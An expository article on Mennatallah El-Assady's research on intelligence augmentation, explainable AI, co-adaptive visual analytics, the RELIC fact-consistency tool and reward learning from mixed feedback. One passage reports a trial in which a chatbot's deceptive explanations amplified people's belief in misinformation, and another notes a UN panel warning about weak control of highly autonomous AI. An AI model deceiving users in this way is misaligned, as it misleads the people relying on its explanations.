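# Mennatallah El-Assady on human-AI collaboration and intelligence augmentation

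## El-Assady's public case for augmenting people

Mennatallah (Menna) El-Assady is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, where she heads the Interactive Visualization and Intelligence Augmentation (IVIA) lab. After a doctorate split between the University of Konstanz in Germany and Ontario Tech in Canada, and early work on the computer analysis of political debates, El-Assady now builds interfaces that let people inspect and correct AI models. Since February 2026, El-Assady has been one of the 40 members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In talks and interviews, El-Assady consistently argues that AI should help people understand and decide better instead of doing both for them. *Menna El-Assady*, a speaker biography from the SNF Nostos festival in Athens, sums this up as "moving beyond passive automation".

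One of El-Assady's early projects illustrates the main terms of her field. *How human and artificial intelligence can augment one another*, an ETH Zurich profile from her time as a postdoctoral fellow, describes political scientists who want to know which topics come up in long transcripts of debates. A language model can sort the passages by grouping blocks of text that frequently occur together, but there are many defensible ways to draw up the categories. El-Assady therefore built interfaces that show the sorting on screen as it happens and let people with no knowledge of programming change it. This is an example of visual analytics, which combines automated data analysis with interactive graphics that let a person steer it. When a category is uncertain, the system offers several and the user chooses. A system in which either the person or the AI can take the next step is called a mixed-initiative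 system. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods for showing people how a model works or why it gave an output, and El-Assady wants these explanations to be true to the model and comprehensible to their audience. The purpose of all this is intelligence augmentation, which means using computers to extend what people can understand and do instead of having computers do the task without them.

### An idea from 1960

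Lennon and Mohamed (2026), in *Putting humans at the centre*, an article for UN News, credit El-Assady with developing the concept of "augmented intelligence" at ETH Zurich. The concept is more than sixty years old. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, foresaw a close partnership in which people would set goals, formulate hypotheses, determine criteria and perform evaluations. Computers were then useful only for solving problems that somebody had already formulated, and Licklider wanted them to help people formulate problems too.

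Two years later, Engelbart (1962) gave the idea its name in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report written at the Stanford Research Institute for the US Air Force's research office. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, to comprehend it as far as their needs require, and to derive solutions. Because the definition includes comprehension as well as solutions, a machine that returned correct answers nobody understood would meet only part of it. El-Assady's emphasis on understanding comes from the same idea.

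El-Assady and colleagues extend the idea to machines that learn. The computers of 1960 followed steps that a programmer had written down, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from its training, and even its makers often cannot tell why it gave a particular answer. People need a way to look inside such a model before they can correct it, and El-Assady looks to visualisation and XAI to provide one.

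### Between manual and automatic

The fullest public version of the case is El-Assady's 2026 talk, *Humans, Machines, and the Space Between*. Its slides show a range from fully manual to fully automatic analysis, with three arrangements in between. With a "human in the loop", a mostly automatic process occasionally stops for a person's input; with "AI in the loop", a person does the work and uses AI for parts of it. El-Assady wants to develop the middle of the range, mixed-initiative analysis. El-Assady argues that every modern profession depends on precision tools, while the tools for working with AI are still blunt, and proposes more precise ones for inspecting models, steering them, timing their interventions and recording what experts know.

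The main principle for designing such a system is "Minimal Feedback for Maximal Gain", which means using people's limited attention where it helps most. In the topic-sorting project, for example, if a political scientist is asked only about the passages the model cannot place, and the model learns from each answer, a few answers can improve the sorting of the whole transcript. Labelling every passage by hand would defeat the purpose of having a model.

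Later in the talk El-Assady introduces "productive friction", which at first seems to conflict with the earlier principle. In interface design, friction is anything that slows the user down, and designers ordinarily try to remove it. El-Assady wants to keep some of it, and rejects full automation as a goal because "full speed in the wrong direction is just a faster way to fail". The two principles are compatible if the interruptions are few and come where a mistake would have serious consequences. The slides suggest a similar division under the heading of constrained co-creation, in which people set the bounds and the AI can be as productive as possible within them.

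The argument against full automation applies only where nobody can be sure of the direction beforehand, because the goal is vague or errors come to light late. For example, an analyst exploring a debate transcript often works out the question while looking at the data. Where the goal is clear and a machine can check the result, automation gets the work done faster, and a compulsory human pause adds delay. The argument therefore supports friction at uncertain points. It does not by itself show that most work should sit in the middle of the range, and El-Assady's own advice on dividing up tasks places a good deal of it at the automatic end.

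### Which tasks to hand over

In *Opening the "black box" with explainable AI* (2026), an interview with the Greek journalism organisation iMEdD, El-Assady describes gladly delegating tasks to AI when they are manual, structured and unambiguous, the input and output are fairly standard, and errors have minor consequences. El-Assady thinks it would be a mistake not to use AI for these tasks, because it saves so much time. In El-Assady's view, people should keep the tasks that are ambiguous, have several acceptable solutions, or rest on personal morality, style and judgement, and where errors have serious consequences. El-Assady warns that someone who delegates all their decisions and their way of writing is "no longer the true author" of the result.

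El-Assady also advises students to think before they turn to AI. She tells them to let it draft their routine emails but to step away from the computer when they need to think hard, because forming one's own thoughts first "will almost always yield better results" than turning to AI at once. The interview includes no evidence for the "almost always". Some indirect support comes from a 2025 experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, which El-Assady's UN panel summarises in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice than students without AI, and students with a tutoring version that gave guided hints did 127% better. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the tutoring version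 reduced the harm. However, the experiment compared kinds of help and did not test whether thinking before using AI works better than thinking afterwards. It also measured learning, which may matter less to an experienced professional with a deadline than to El-Assady's students.

Even so, El-Assady does not recommend banning AI tools. When managers forbid them, staff use them anyway where nobody can monitor it, a practice known as "shadow AI". El-Assady advises newsrooms to train journalists to judge when a tool is suitable, and to work with developers over a long period on specialised tools instead of just buying a product and installing it.

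El-Assady describes a delegable task as one that is unambiguous and in which errors do little harm, but some tasks meet only the first condition. Suppose a newsroom asks a language model for a short biography of a newly appointed minister. Choosing what goes in is plainly the journalist's task. Whether to mention a fraud inquiry that ended twenty years ago without charges, for example, is a matter of fairness and news judgement, with more than one defensible answer. The minister's year of birth has exactly one right answer, but if the paper prints the wrong year, it has to publish a correction and loses some of its readers' trust.

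El-Assady answers this case in the interview, although without presenting the answer as part of the rule. In El-Assady's example, a model may give a birth year as 1991 in one draft and 1998 in the next. The group's RELIC tool marks such contradictions so that a journalist can look them up. The AI writes the sentence and the person verifies it. Delegation therefore has at least two parts, producing something and vouching for it, and a newsroom can hand over the first while keeping the second. The rule has the opposite problem with headlines. It would keep them with people because they depend on style, but an editor can dismiss ten bad suggestions from a machine in a few seconds. The rule is too coarse for either case if it is used to sort whole tasks into two bins, and it works better as a list of questions to ask about each step.

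### Better teams, or decisions people should own

El-Assady's statements tend to combine two arguments for all this advice. One is about performance. "Together, humans and computers perform better than they would on their own," El-Assady says in the ETH Zurich profile, and the 2026 slides close with the claim that human-AI teams can solve harder problems than either could alone. The other is about agency, meaning control over how a task proceeds and responsibility for its decisions. On this argument, some decisions belong to people even if a machine would make them better. The remark about authorship is an example, since an essay that a machine wrote is not the student's, however good it is.

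The performance argument depends on people and machines being good at different things. In the profile, El-Assady explains that a model groups text that occurs together, whereas a human reader takes in the wider context and brings broad general knowledge. That was a fair description of topic models, but it is a weaker reason now that language models have learned from a large part of what people have written and have a great deal of general knowledge themselves. The abstract of a Cambridge talk, El-Assady (2024), in *Visual, Interactive, and Explainable Human-AI Collaboration*, pairs AI's efficiency with humans' "effectiveness". The later abstract of *Humans, Machines, and the Space Between* instead describes the human contribution as "contextual expertise". Two abstracts are thin evidence for a change of mind, but the later phrase is easier to defend, because an expert may know things about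 a particular archive, patient or parliament that were never written down, and no model can have learned those.

Whether teams do perform better has to be tested by experiment, and the answer can change with each generation of models. The agency argument does not depend on those results. If AI alone came to beat every mixed team at writing editorials, El-Assady could still hold that a newspaper's editors should decide its positions. Following the argument may therefore mean accepting worse outcomes, and how reasonable this is depends on who bears them. A columnist who insists on writing every sentence mainly risks a duller column. A patient waiting for a scan result has little stake in the radiologist's sense of authorship and a large one in the accuracy of the reading. The patient may still want a human to answer for the diagnosis, but that person could do so even if a machine had made the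 reading.

In the iMEdD interview, El-Assady combines the two arguments in one step, reasoning that people must retain their agency because getting ambiguous tasks wrong has serious consequences. As an argument about performance, this holds only if people, or people with AI, get such tasks wrong less often than AI alone. Otherwise, the serious consequences are a reason to choose whichever of them errs least. As an argument about agency, it also requires the premise that responsibility for grave decisions should rest with someone who can be held to account. El-Assady may well accept both premises, but a reader who doubts the first can still accept much of the conclusion on the basis of the second.

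### At the United Nations

El-Assady has taken the same themes into public policy. The UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel in August 2025, and the Secretary-General chose its members from more than 2,600 applications, according to ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers to which El-Assady belongs. The panel assesses evidence and does not make rules. In April 2026 El-Assady told Lennon and Mohamed that its members wanted to ensure "that humans are central to decision-making", and were trying to work out when to rely on human expertise and when to automate. Part of that work is understanding how people and AI keep adapting to each other.

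El-Assady also called for public digital infrastructure, so that everyone who wants to develop AI has the resources to do it, and for models that cover more of the world's cultures and languages. Both requests draw on practical experience. At a Geneva session in July 2025, recorded in Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025), El-Assady presented a language model that researchers at ETH Zurich and its sister institute EPFL had built on a public Swiss supercomputer. They trained it on more than a thousand languages and documented every step so that others could replicate the model or host it themselves.

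In April, El-Assady also proposed watermarking content to show whether a person or an AI had produced it. When iMEdD asked about this later, El-Assady was more guarded, said that watermarking was not a primary area of expertise, and pointed to a flaw in one family of methods. Some checkers calculate how likely a given model is to produce a certain sequence of words. They report that AI wrote the US Constitution, because models have memorised the text and assign a high probability to every word. This objection applies to detecting AI text after the fact rather than to watermarking. A watermark is a signal that the generating system deliberately adds to its output, so a memorised document need not trigger it. However, watermarks cover only systems whose makers agree to add them.

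The United Nations panel published its first report in July 2026, and the report covers all four themes, though not at equal length. Its position on human decision-making is close to El-Assady's rule. The panel writes that having a person check the final result, or even every stage, does not guarantee better results, and that people should be placed where uncertainty is high, where context matters deeply, where the task requires ethical judgement, or where no automatic check of the result exists yet. El-Assady's version in the interview lacks the last criterion, which would have helped with the minister's biography, since software can check a birth year against a reliable register but cannot check a judgement about fairness that way. The panel adds that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement.

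The panel reports that the United States holds 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. It wants more investment in computing infrastructure in countries that have little, but says this need not be entirely public, which is a looser demand than El-Assady's. The panel discusses languages at greater length. People speak more than 7,000 of them, and AI developers serve only a small fraction well. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The panel gives watermarking half a sentence, saying that the tools are advancing but that it is still becoming harder to tell human-made content from AI-made content.

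These overlaps do not show which passages, if any, El-Assady wrote or influenced. Forty people are responsible for the text, and under its disclaimer no member need endorse every point. The same caution applies to passages critics dislike, such as the definition of AI, which Salvaggio (2026) faults in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* for leaving out the people who design the systems. It also applies to the panel's warnings that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking, and that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. No statement by El-Assady on catastrophic risk or superintelligence turned up in these interviews and talks.

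## The conceptual papers on explanation and mutual adaptation

People can take charge of the uncertain steps in a task only if they can tell what the model is doing. In the iMEdD interview, El-Assady says that an explanation of a model must be faithful, meaning it reflects what actually happens inside the model, and comprehensible to the people who see it. An explanation can easily meet one requirement and fail the other. A printout of every number in the calculation is faithful, but a film critic would learn nothing from it. "The program noticed that the reviewer enjoyed the acting" is easy to understand but may have no connection with the calculation.

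According to El-Assady, two research communities tend to meet one requirement each. Machine learning researchers concentrate on making explanations faithful to the model, but non-experts often struggle to understand them. Human-centred researchers produce clear, plausible explanations, but often cannot guarantee that these match the model's internal processes. This is probably because each community tests what it can test most easily. Machine learning researchers can compare an explanation with the model's behaviour without recruiting participants, while human-centred researchers can ask users whether an explanation makes sense without examining how the model works.

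El-Assady proposes to meet both requirements with "contextual interactive explainability". This means explaining a model in the setting where people use it, to the particular audience that uses it, through an interface that lets them ask what is happening as it happens. A developer may need to see the internal mechanism, while somebody drafting a text may only need to know whether the model is making something up. A static explanation can be faithful, and comprehensible to its intended audience, but users get it once, in a fixed form, and cannot question or change it, so it stays the same even when they misunderstand it.

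### The rationalization tree

*Beware the Rationalization Trap!* (Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2022) gives the most detailed argument for why this matters. Everyone who speaks a language has a mental model of how it works, which they use to predict and interpret what they read. They mostly apply it without thinking, and they notice the meaning of a sentence far more than its structure. A language model picks up patterns in text that often do not match human intuition. When an explanation of a language model leaves gaps, people fill them with their own knowledge of language. The reasons they supply can be plausible but untrue, which Sevastjanova and El-Assady call harmful rationalization.

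The explanations they had in mind were mainly heatmaps. They cite a survey of more than 200 papers, about 44% of which used methods that score each word for its influence on the model's output. Researchers often show these scores as colours over the text. Fewer than 1% of the papers used counterfactuals, which show how the output would change if the input were different, although theory suggests people prefer them. In the user studies they cite, heatmaps helped people predict a model's behaviour only a little or not at all.

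Sevastjanova and El-Assady use a decision tree to show how an explanation can succeed or fail. To illustrate its branches with an invented example, suppose a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative wrongly labels this one positive: "Brilliant cast, clever script, and I could not wait for it to end." The program relied on the word "script" because the favourable reviews in its training data happened to mention scripts more often. A heatmap then colours the word that supposedly mattered most.

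The tree splits first on whether the explanation is faithful. Suppose a faithful heatmap highlights "script". A developer who knows the training data expects this, keeps the same mental model and gains a truthful understanding of the program. A film critic might have expected "brilliant" or "clever" instead. If the critic accepts that the program relies on a word that expresses no praise, they change their mental model and also gain a truthful understanding. If they cannot accept this and decide that the program must have been rewarding the film for its good writing, the result is rationalization, even though the heatmap was correct.

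An unfaithful heatmap might colour "end" instead. A critic who believes it may conclude that the program relies on the last word of a review, and so replace a vague idea with a false one. Sevastjanova and El-Assady call this outcome dangerous. A sceptical critic disregards the heatmap and avoids the false belief, but is left with no understanding of the program.

The paper leaves out a possibly worse case, in which an unfaithful heatmap colours "brilliant", as the critic expected. An odd result such as "end" at least gives the critic a reason to check, but an expected one gives no reason for doubt and makes the critic more confident in a wrong account. Because the critic sees only the coloured word, they cannot tell whether doubting the heatmap would be a mistake or would protect them from error. Users should therefore adapt their mental models only when somebody has measured the explanation's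 faithfulness. Sevastjanova and El-Assady accept that an explanation's effect is uncertain when nobody knows how faithful it is.

They present the tree as a thought experiment and leave measuring rationalization to later user studies. For the dangerous branch, they cite a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the heatmaps were random. The finding suggests that people do not reliably notice a worthless explanation, though more trust is not the same as a changed mental model. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which a chatbot's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. The deceptive explanations made false claims about the world, and the trial did not test false accounts of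 how the chatbot had reached its answer.

### Completeness and the proposed remedies

A faithful explanation can still cause problems if it is incomplete. The heatmap that colours "script" does not show why the word mattered, so the critic can explain it with the theory about good writing. Sevastjanova and El-Assady expect an incomplete explanation to lead to partial understanding, rationalization or no change, and nobody can predict which.

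They make completeness one of three conditions for success, along with faithfulness and a fit with the user's mental model, but they concede that complete explanations are difficult and sometimes impossible to produce. Applied strictly, this condition would rule out nearly every explanation of a large model, and any that met it would be far too long to comprehend. Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which they also cite, suggests a more workable standard. People rarely expect to hear every cause of an event, and a good explainer leaves out the causes that the listener already knows. An explanation would then be complete if it answered the user's question. The critic needs to know only about the word "script" and its history in the training data to understand why the program got this review wrong.

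The paper proposes six kinds of remedy:

- Measure how faithful explanations are, find out what users believe before explaining anything, and use language and metaphors they know.
- Check from time to time what users have understood, and correct them if they are wrong.
- Build explanations from small units, so that the system can add detail or try another type when a user misunderstands.
- Let users explore contrasts, for instance by changing "script" to "soundtrack" to see whether the label changes.
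- Add explanations in ordinary language to the numerical scores.
- Have several people work together, so that they can compare their mental models.

The second remedy gives the strongest reason for interaction, because a question can reveal that the critic has settled on the wrong theory, which a static heatmap cannot do. If the system asked whether the mere mention of a script would push the label towards positive, a critic who believes in the good-writing theory would answer no, and the system could correct the mistake. It is difficult to do this without annoying people. In *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations*, Liu, Li and Briskin (2026) set out a plan for explanations that adapt to their audience. They warn that direct questions can disrupt the exchange, while people's actions on the screen may reveal too little about what they have understood. They add that the memory features of current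 chatbots may not distinguish what users know from what they misunderstand.

Adding ordinary language is the riskiest of the six. Sevastjanova and El-Assady refer to a technique, named "AI Rationalization" by its inventors, that translates an AI agent's internal states and actions into natural language. Such sentences are easy to understand, but "I noticed praise for the script" would lead the critic into the mistake the paper warns about. A fluent explanation needs to be checked for faithfulness as much as a heatmap does, and perhaps more, because it gives the reader fewer reasons to be suspicious.

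### Whether language models learn meaning

Sevastjanova and El-Assady base their warning on the premise that language models learn the form of language and not its meaning. They took this premise from a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller, who argued that a system trained only on text lacks the signal needed to learn meaning. Other researchers dispute this argument. The premise also dates from the period of BERT, a Google model that researchers typically adapted to narrow tasks such as sorting reviews.

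The premise is now out of date as a description of how developers train language models. Many current models also learn from images, from people's ratings of their answers, and from automatic checks on whether their code runs or their solutions are correct. Whether any of this amounts to learning meaning is a separate dispute, and work by El-Assady's group shows why experiments may not settle it. El-Assady's 2026 slides include a 2025 case study of how a model distinguishes senses of the word "cell", which can belong to a body, a prison or a telephone. A model can learn to tell these senses apart using only the neighbouring words, so Bender and Koller could accept such a result without giving up their view, while somebody who thinks that meaning consists of patterns of use would count it as evidence against them.

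The tree needs only the weaker premise that models process language differently from people, and there is still good evidence for this. In the same slides, El-Assady reports that RedPajama, an openly available model, was sensitive to extra blank spaces in a prompt, which a human reader would ignore. A user who assumes the model reads as people do will therefore sometimes explain its behaviour wrongly, whether or not the model represents meaning.

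Moving from sorting text to writing it creates a more practical problem for the tree. El-Assady co-wrote *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024), which deals with models that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The review sorter makes a single decision, which one heatmap can cover. A 200-word answer takes at least 200 decisions, each of which depends on the ones before, and a heatmap may score fragments of the same word differently. The paper calls for methods that explain whole words and for controlled tests of explanation methods, but a complete explanation is even harder to achieve than it was in 2022.

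### Explanation as communication

The tree mainly covers whether users accept an explanation, but users may also misread one. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) cites an experiment by Schuff and colleagues in which irrelevant factors such as word length distorted people's understanding of heatmaps over text. In the invented review, "brilliant" might look more important than "cast" because its patch of colour is larger. The critic would then misread the heatmap even if it were faithful and the critic were willing to learn.

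The model in *Which Biases and Reasoning Pitfalls do Explanations Trigger?* (El-Assady and Moruzzi, 2022) can describe this kind of failure. It treats explanation as communication between a sender and a receiver. El-Assady and Moruzzi use it to examine how the sender's intention, and the strategy chosen to carry it out, affect the receiver's perception of the explanation. The designer of the heatmap intends to show which words had influence and chooses colour to do so, but the critic perceives large and small patches. Considering both sender and receiver makes it possible to ask where a misunderstanding arose. El-Assady and Moruzzi also discuss the biases and reasoning errors that explanations can cause.

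*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a work of philosophy, argues that a model of an explanation has to represent both what the listener knows and the decisions the listener faces. A critic deciding whether to let the program sort an archive needs to know how often the word "script" misleads it, while the developer needs to know which training data to change. Both could understand the same heatmap and still lack the information they need, so an explanation meant to help somebody decide must be more than comprehensible.

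When a chatbot explains its own answer, it is less clear who the sender is. The intention behind a heatmap is its designer's, but no person chose what the chatbot's particular explanation would contain. The user can ask follow-up questions, as contextual interactive explainability requires, and the sender-receiver model can still describe how the user interprets the explanation. But further conversation with the chatbot does not settle whether the explanation is faithful, that is, whether it reflects how the chatbot arrived at its answer.

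### How person and system adapt to each other

*Learning and Teaching in Co-Adaptive Guidance for Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (Sperrle, Jeitler et al., 2020), which El-Assady co-authored, applies to guidance the idea that both sides of a conversation can learn. Guidance is the help that one partner gives the other to close a knowledge gap during a task. El-Assady and her co-authors observed that guidance in visual analytics often fails to adapt, and proposed that user and system should both change over time. *Co-Adaptive Visual Data Analysis and Guidance Processes* (Sperrle, Jeitler et al., 2021) develops this proposal in detail.

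In their account, each partner keeps a model of the data, a model of the task and a model of the other partner. The system's model of the user covers knowledge, preferences and possible biases, and the user's mental model of the system covers its abilities and weaknesses. One partner acts and expects a certain reaction. The other observes and interprets the action, may update its models, and responds. The first then compares the response with what it expected and may adapt in turn.

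Sperrle and colleagues distinguish four ways this happens. Confusingly, each is named after the partner that adapts, so "user teaching" means that the system teaches the user. The examples below use the political scientist who sorts a debate transcript into topics.

| Name | Who starts | Who adapts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User teaching | System | User | The system points out passages that the analyst has not looked at |
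| System teaching | User | System | The analyst moves a passage to a different topic |
| User learning | User | User | The analyst asks why a passage belongs to a topic |
| System learning | System | System | The system asks which of two topics fits a passage better |

At first, the system should only observe and build its models, since early suggestions would irritate the user. It then makes suggestions and learns from the user's reactions. Finally, it carries out steps it predicts the user will take, and the user can review them and intervene. Sperrle and colleagues derived these phases from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to set learning goals and test whether students have reached them, because they wanted goals that researchers could also test in machines.

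The aim in 2021 was a high degree of automation that the user could still understand and control. This is compatible with El-Assady's later rejection of full automation only if people actually review what the system does, and they may do so less as its suggestions improve. The paper also contains little on how a system would detect when to return to an earlier phase.

The theory also depends on what users expect of a system that adapts. Sperrle and colleagues suggest, for example, that a small correction should cause only a small change and that the system should adapt quickly. To their knowledge, nobody had tested these expectations in co-adaptive systems. Some of the expectations conflict, because a system that learns a lot from one correction adapts quickly, but a single accidental click can then make it adapt wrongly. If each correction has only a small effect, the analyst has to repeat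 it many times.

A more serious problem is that the two partners can come to agree on something false. Suppose the analyst suspects that one party talks constantly about immigration, and moves every doubtful passage from that party into the immigration topic. The system learns to sort later passages the same way, and the totals then appear to confirm the suspicion. Sperrle and colleagues recognise that users can teach a system their errors. They propose a sandbox where users can safely probe what the system has learned, and ask whether it should sometimes reject bad input. The system could check a factual label against other people's labels. But when the dispute is about what the categories should be, a system that overrules the analyst takes over part of the judgement that El-Assady wants people to keep.

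The first author, now Sperrle-Roth, later made the idea the subject of a dissertation, *Co-Adaptive Guidance in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2026). *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It recommends moving from fixed targets that imitate human behaviour to objectives for a whole course of interaction, in which human and model behaviour change together.

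### A design space for human-AI collaboration

In *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, Holter and El-Assady (2024) combine agency, guidance and adaptation in one scheme for describing systems, which they call a design space. It is a set of questions, or dimensions, each with a few possible answers. They searched the literature since 2010, collected the properties that conceptual papers used to describe collaboration, and merged the duplicates, which left 17 dimensions in five categories. They then interviewed nine doctoral and postdoctoral researchers for an hour or more each, revising the scheme after each of the first four interviews and once more after the other five.

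The final version has nine dimensions under three headings. Agency covers who is in control and how the system determines this. Interaction covers why the partners communicate, how specific the guidance is, what it is about, and whether feedback is deliberate or inferred from behaviour. Adaptation covers who learns, what they learn, and whether this improves their work on the task or their communication.

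The distinction between pre-determined and negotiated agency is the most useful part. With pre-determined agency, designers fix the roles beforehand, as in a car that a person drives in the city and the AI drives on the motorway. With negotiated agency, the partners settle the roles during the task. This is more flexible, but it requires a way to judge who is better placed to act and what else each could be doing. Many tasks have conflicting goals and no agreed measure of success, so the judgement can become a matter of preference.

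Holter and El-Assady concede that designers must still set the terms of a negotiation in advance, which blurs the distinction. They classify their group's system for refining topic models as negotiated because its AI agents start acting on their own once they have learned the user's preferences. But the system's designers decided that learned preferences would have this effect. The difference is one of degree, in how much the user's behaviour can change the outcome.

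The interviews provide modest support for the scheme. Most participants came from visual analytics, explainable AI or language processing, and none took part as a doctor, journalist or other end user. The interviewer showed them the scheme's then-current main categories before they had finished proposing their own, and sometimes argued against their criticisms. Their agreement suggests that researchers in these fields find the scheme sensible, but it is weak evidence that the nine dimensions are the right ones. Participants often asked when agency is decided, but Holter and El-Assady left this out because the answer varies so much between tasks. As a result, the scheme cannot distinguish a system that learns only at the start from one that keeps improving, although co-adaptation is by definition a process over time.

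The scheme also treats people and AI symmetrically. In early versions, the AI gave guidance and the human gave feedback, but participants, particularly those with a machine learning background, objected to the assumption that humans are superior. Symmetry makes the scheme more general, since it can describe an AI that asks a person for help. But the scheme cannot represent El-Assady's view that some decisions belong to people even when a machine would decide better. Holter and El-Assady define agency as control together with responsibility for decisions, but their categories cover only control.

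Human learning gets the least attention. Holter and El-Assady assume that a person always learns something from using a system, so their scheme has no category for a person who learns nothing, or who loses a skill by relying on the AI. Some participants found it too crude to describe human learning as better task performance or better communication, and Holter and El-Assady put the problem outside the scope of the paper. This is a large omission for intelligence augmentation, because an analyst who understands a debate better after a month with the system and one who only accepts its suggestions faster could both count as improving at the task.

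## Systems and user studies from El-Assady's group

In the 2026 talk, El-Assady divides the tools people need to work with AI into four kinds. Inspection tools show what a model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Steering tools use people's feedback to change what a model does. Accompaniment tools determine when a system should step in while someone is working. Grounding tools record what people know or mean but have not written down, so that others can check it. El-Assady and her co-authors have built systems of all four kinds and tested some with people and others only with simulated users.

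### Inspection: comparing a model's answers

*RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023), which El-Assady co-wrote, presents the tool that marks contradictions for journalists. El-Assady's slides list the tool under inspection, although it only compares the model's outputs and does not look inside the model. Before building it, the team watched five people, including a journalist and two language researchers, check facts in a language model's text. The participants asked the model for the same text several times, but found more than three versions too many to compare. The interface could also display the probability of each word, but this was little help, because a low probability may only mean that the model could just as easily have written "football player" as "footballer".

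RELIC does the comparison automatically. It collects more responses to the same prompt, splits the displayed response into individual claims and turns each claim into a question. One language model then looks for the answer to each question in every other response, and another checks which answers agree and which contradict each other. A small bar above the relevant word shows the result.

El-Assady's example of the inconsistent birth year shows how the score works. Suppose the displayed biography gives 1991, and RELIC collects 20 more biographies. Twelve also give 1991, five give 1998 and three mention no year. The claim's consistency score is 12 out of 20, or 0.6, and the bar shows both the support and the disagreement. A journalist who clicks on it can read the five sentences that give 1998, but still has to look up the right year because the counts can't establish it.

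If 1998 is correct but 19 of the 20 answers give 1991, the score rises to 0.95 and the journalist has almost no reason to check. All the answers come from the same model, so they can all contain the same mistake. iMEdD quotes El-Assady as saying that the method can use 20 or 100 variations, but a larger sample only measures more precisely how often the model repeats a claim. Cheng and colleagues found a real case in which a model consistently gave the actor Chadwick Boseman's birth year as 1977 instead of 1976.

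They also measured how well the score separates true claims from false ones, using 181 biographies by InstructGPT and 157 by ChatGPT, two OpenAI models of the time. Human annotators had already labelled the claims. With 20 extra samples, a true claim scored higher than a false one about 86% of the time for InstructGPT and 76% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT repeated its errors more, with 28% of its samples supporting a false claim on average, against 16% for InstructGPT. True claims had support from only 56% to 63% of samples on average, so RELIC also casts doubt on many correct details. Of the 91 genuine errors that InstructGPT repeated most consistently, 40 came from describing the wrong person. Both models are now obsolete, and the figures may be quite different for current ones.

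In the user study, ten people used RELIC to check a generated biography of Don Featherstone, creator of the pink plastic flamingo. On seven-point scales, they gave it 5.7 for ease of use and 5.9 for enjoyment, but only 4.6 for their confidence in using it. Some participants deleted claims that most samples left out but none contradicted, while others kept them. Some made doubtful claims vaguer, for instance by changing "2007" to "2000s".

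All ten participants said they would never compare several answers in an ordinary chatbot, so RELIC got them to do a kind of checking they otherwise skipped. But no group did the task without RELIC, and the researchers did not count the errors participants caught or the true details they removed, so it is unknown whether the edited biographies were more accurate. Three participants wanted evidence from outside the model, which is also the way to correct an error the model repeats consistently. Many chatbots now provide some of this evidence by searching the web and linking to pages.

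### Steering: learning from several kinds of feedback

Developers often train an AI agent by giving it a numerical reward for good behaviour. When nobody can write down a formula for the reward, they train a second model, the reward model, to infer it from human feedback. Usually a person sees two attempts at a task and picks the better one. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six types of feedback:

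- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two attempts
- demonstrations of good behaviour
- corrections of a flawed attempt
- descriptions, which give a score to a kind of situation and action
- comparisons between two such descriptions

A program, not people, generated all of this feedback, using the true reward, which the learning agent could not see, and agents that had already mastered the task. The tests covered ten simulated environments, mostly walking robots and motorway driving. Both types of description generally worked best, though demonstrations did better with a swimming robot. The simulation may have favoured descriptions, because each one gave the true average reward for a cluster of similar moments, while a rating summarised up to 50 steps as one number out of ten. No person could score a situation so exactly, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard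 to collect in practice.

They then combined all six types by averaging the reward models. The average matched the best single type with one running robot, but with a walking robot it did no better than a typical single type and sometimes did worse.

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, replaced the averaging. Their method infers a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, where a stop means that a supervisor has interrupted the agent. For any candidate reward function R, it asks how likely the observed feedback would be if R were correct, and multiplies the answers:

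P(R | all feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R)

Each type of feedback has its own formula. For comparisons, if the setting for human error is 1, the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)). When R gives A one point more than B, this probability is 73%, so a person's choice of B is evidence against R but does not rule it out. Nobody has to decide how many ratings one demonstration is worth, but the method still needs an assumption about how error-prone each type of feedback is.

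The table gives the average results of ten runs. A score of 0 means that the agent did no better than random, and 100 means that it did as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

| Environment | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | All four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 95.3 |
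| Acrobot (swinging a jointed arm) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 93.5 |

Combining the types of feedback helped most in the grid worlds, where no single type was reliable. With the lunar lander, demonstrations alone did better than all four types together. The combination had an advantage in these tests because it received more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues gave every method the same amount, combinations still matched or beat the best single type in the three control tasks, but in the grid worlds one informative type often did better than a combination.

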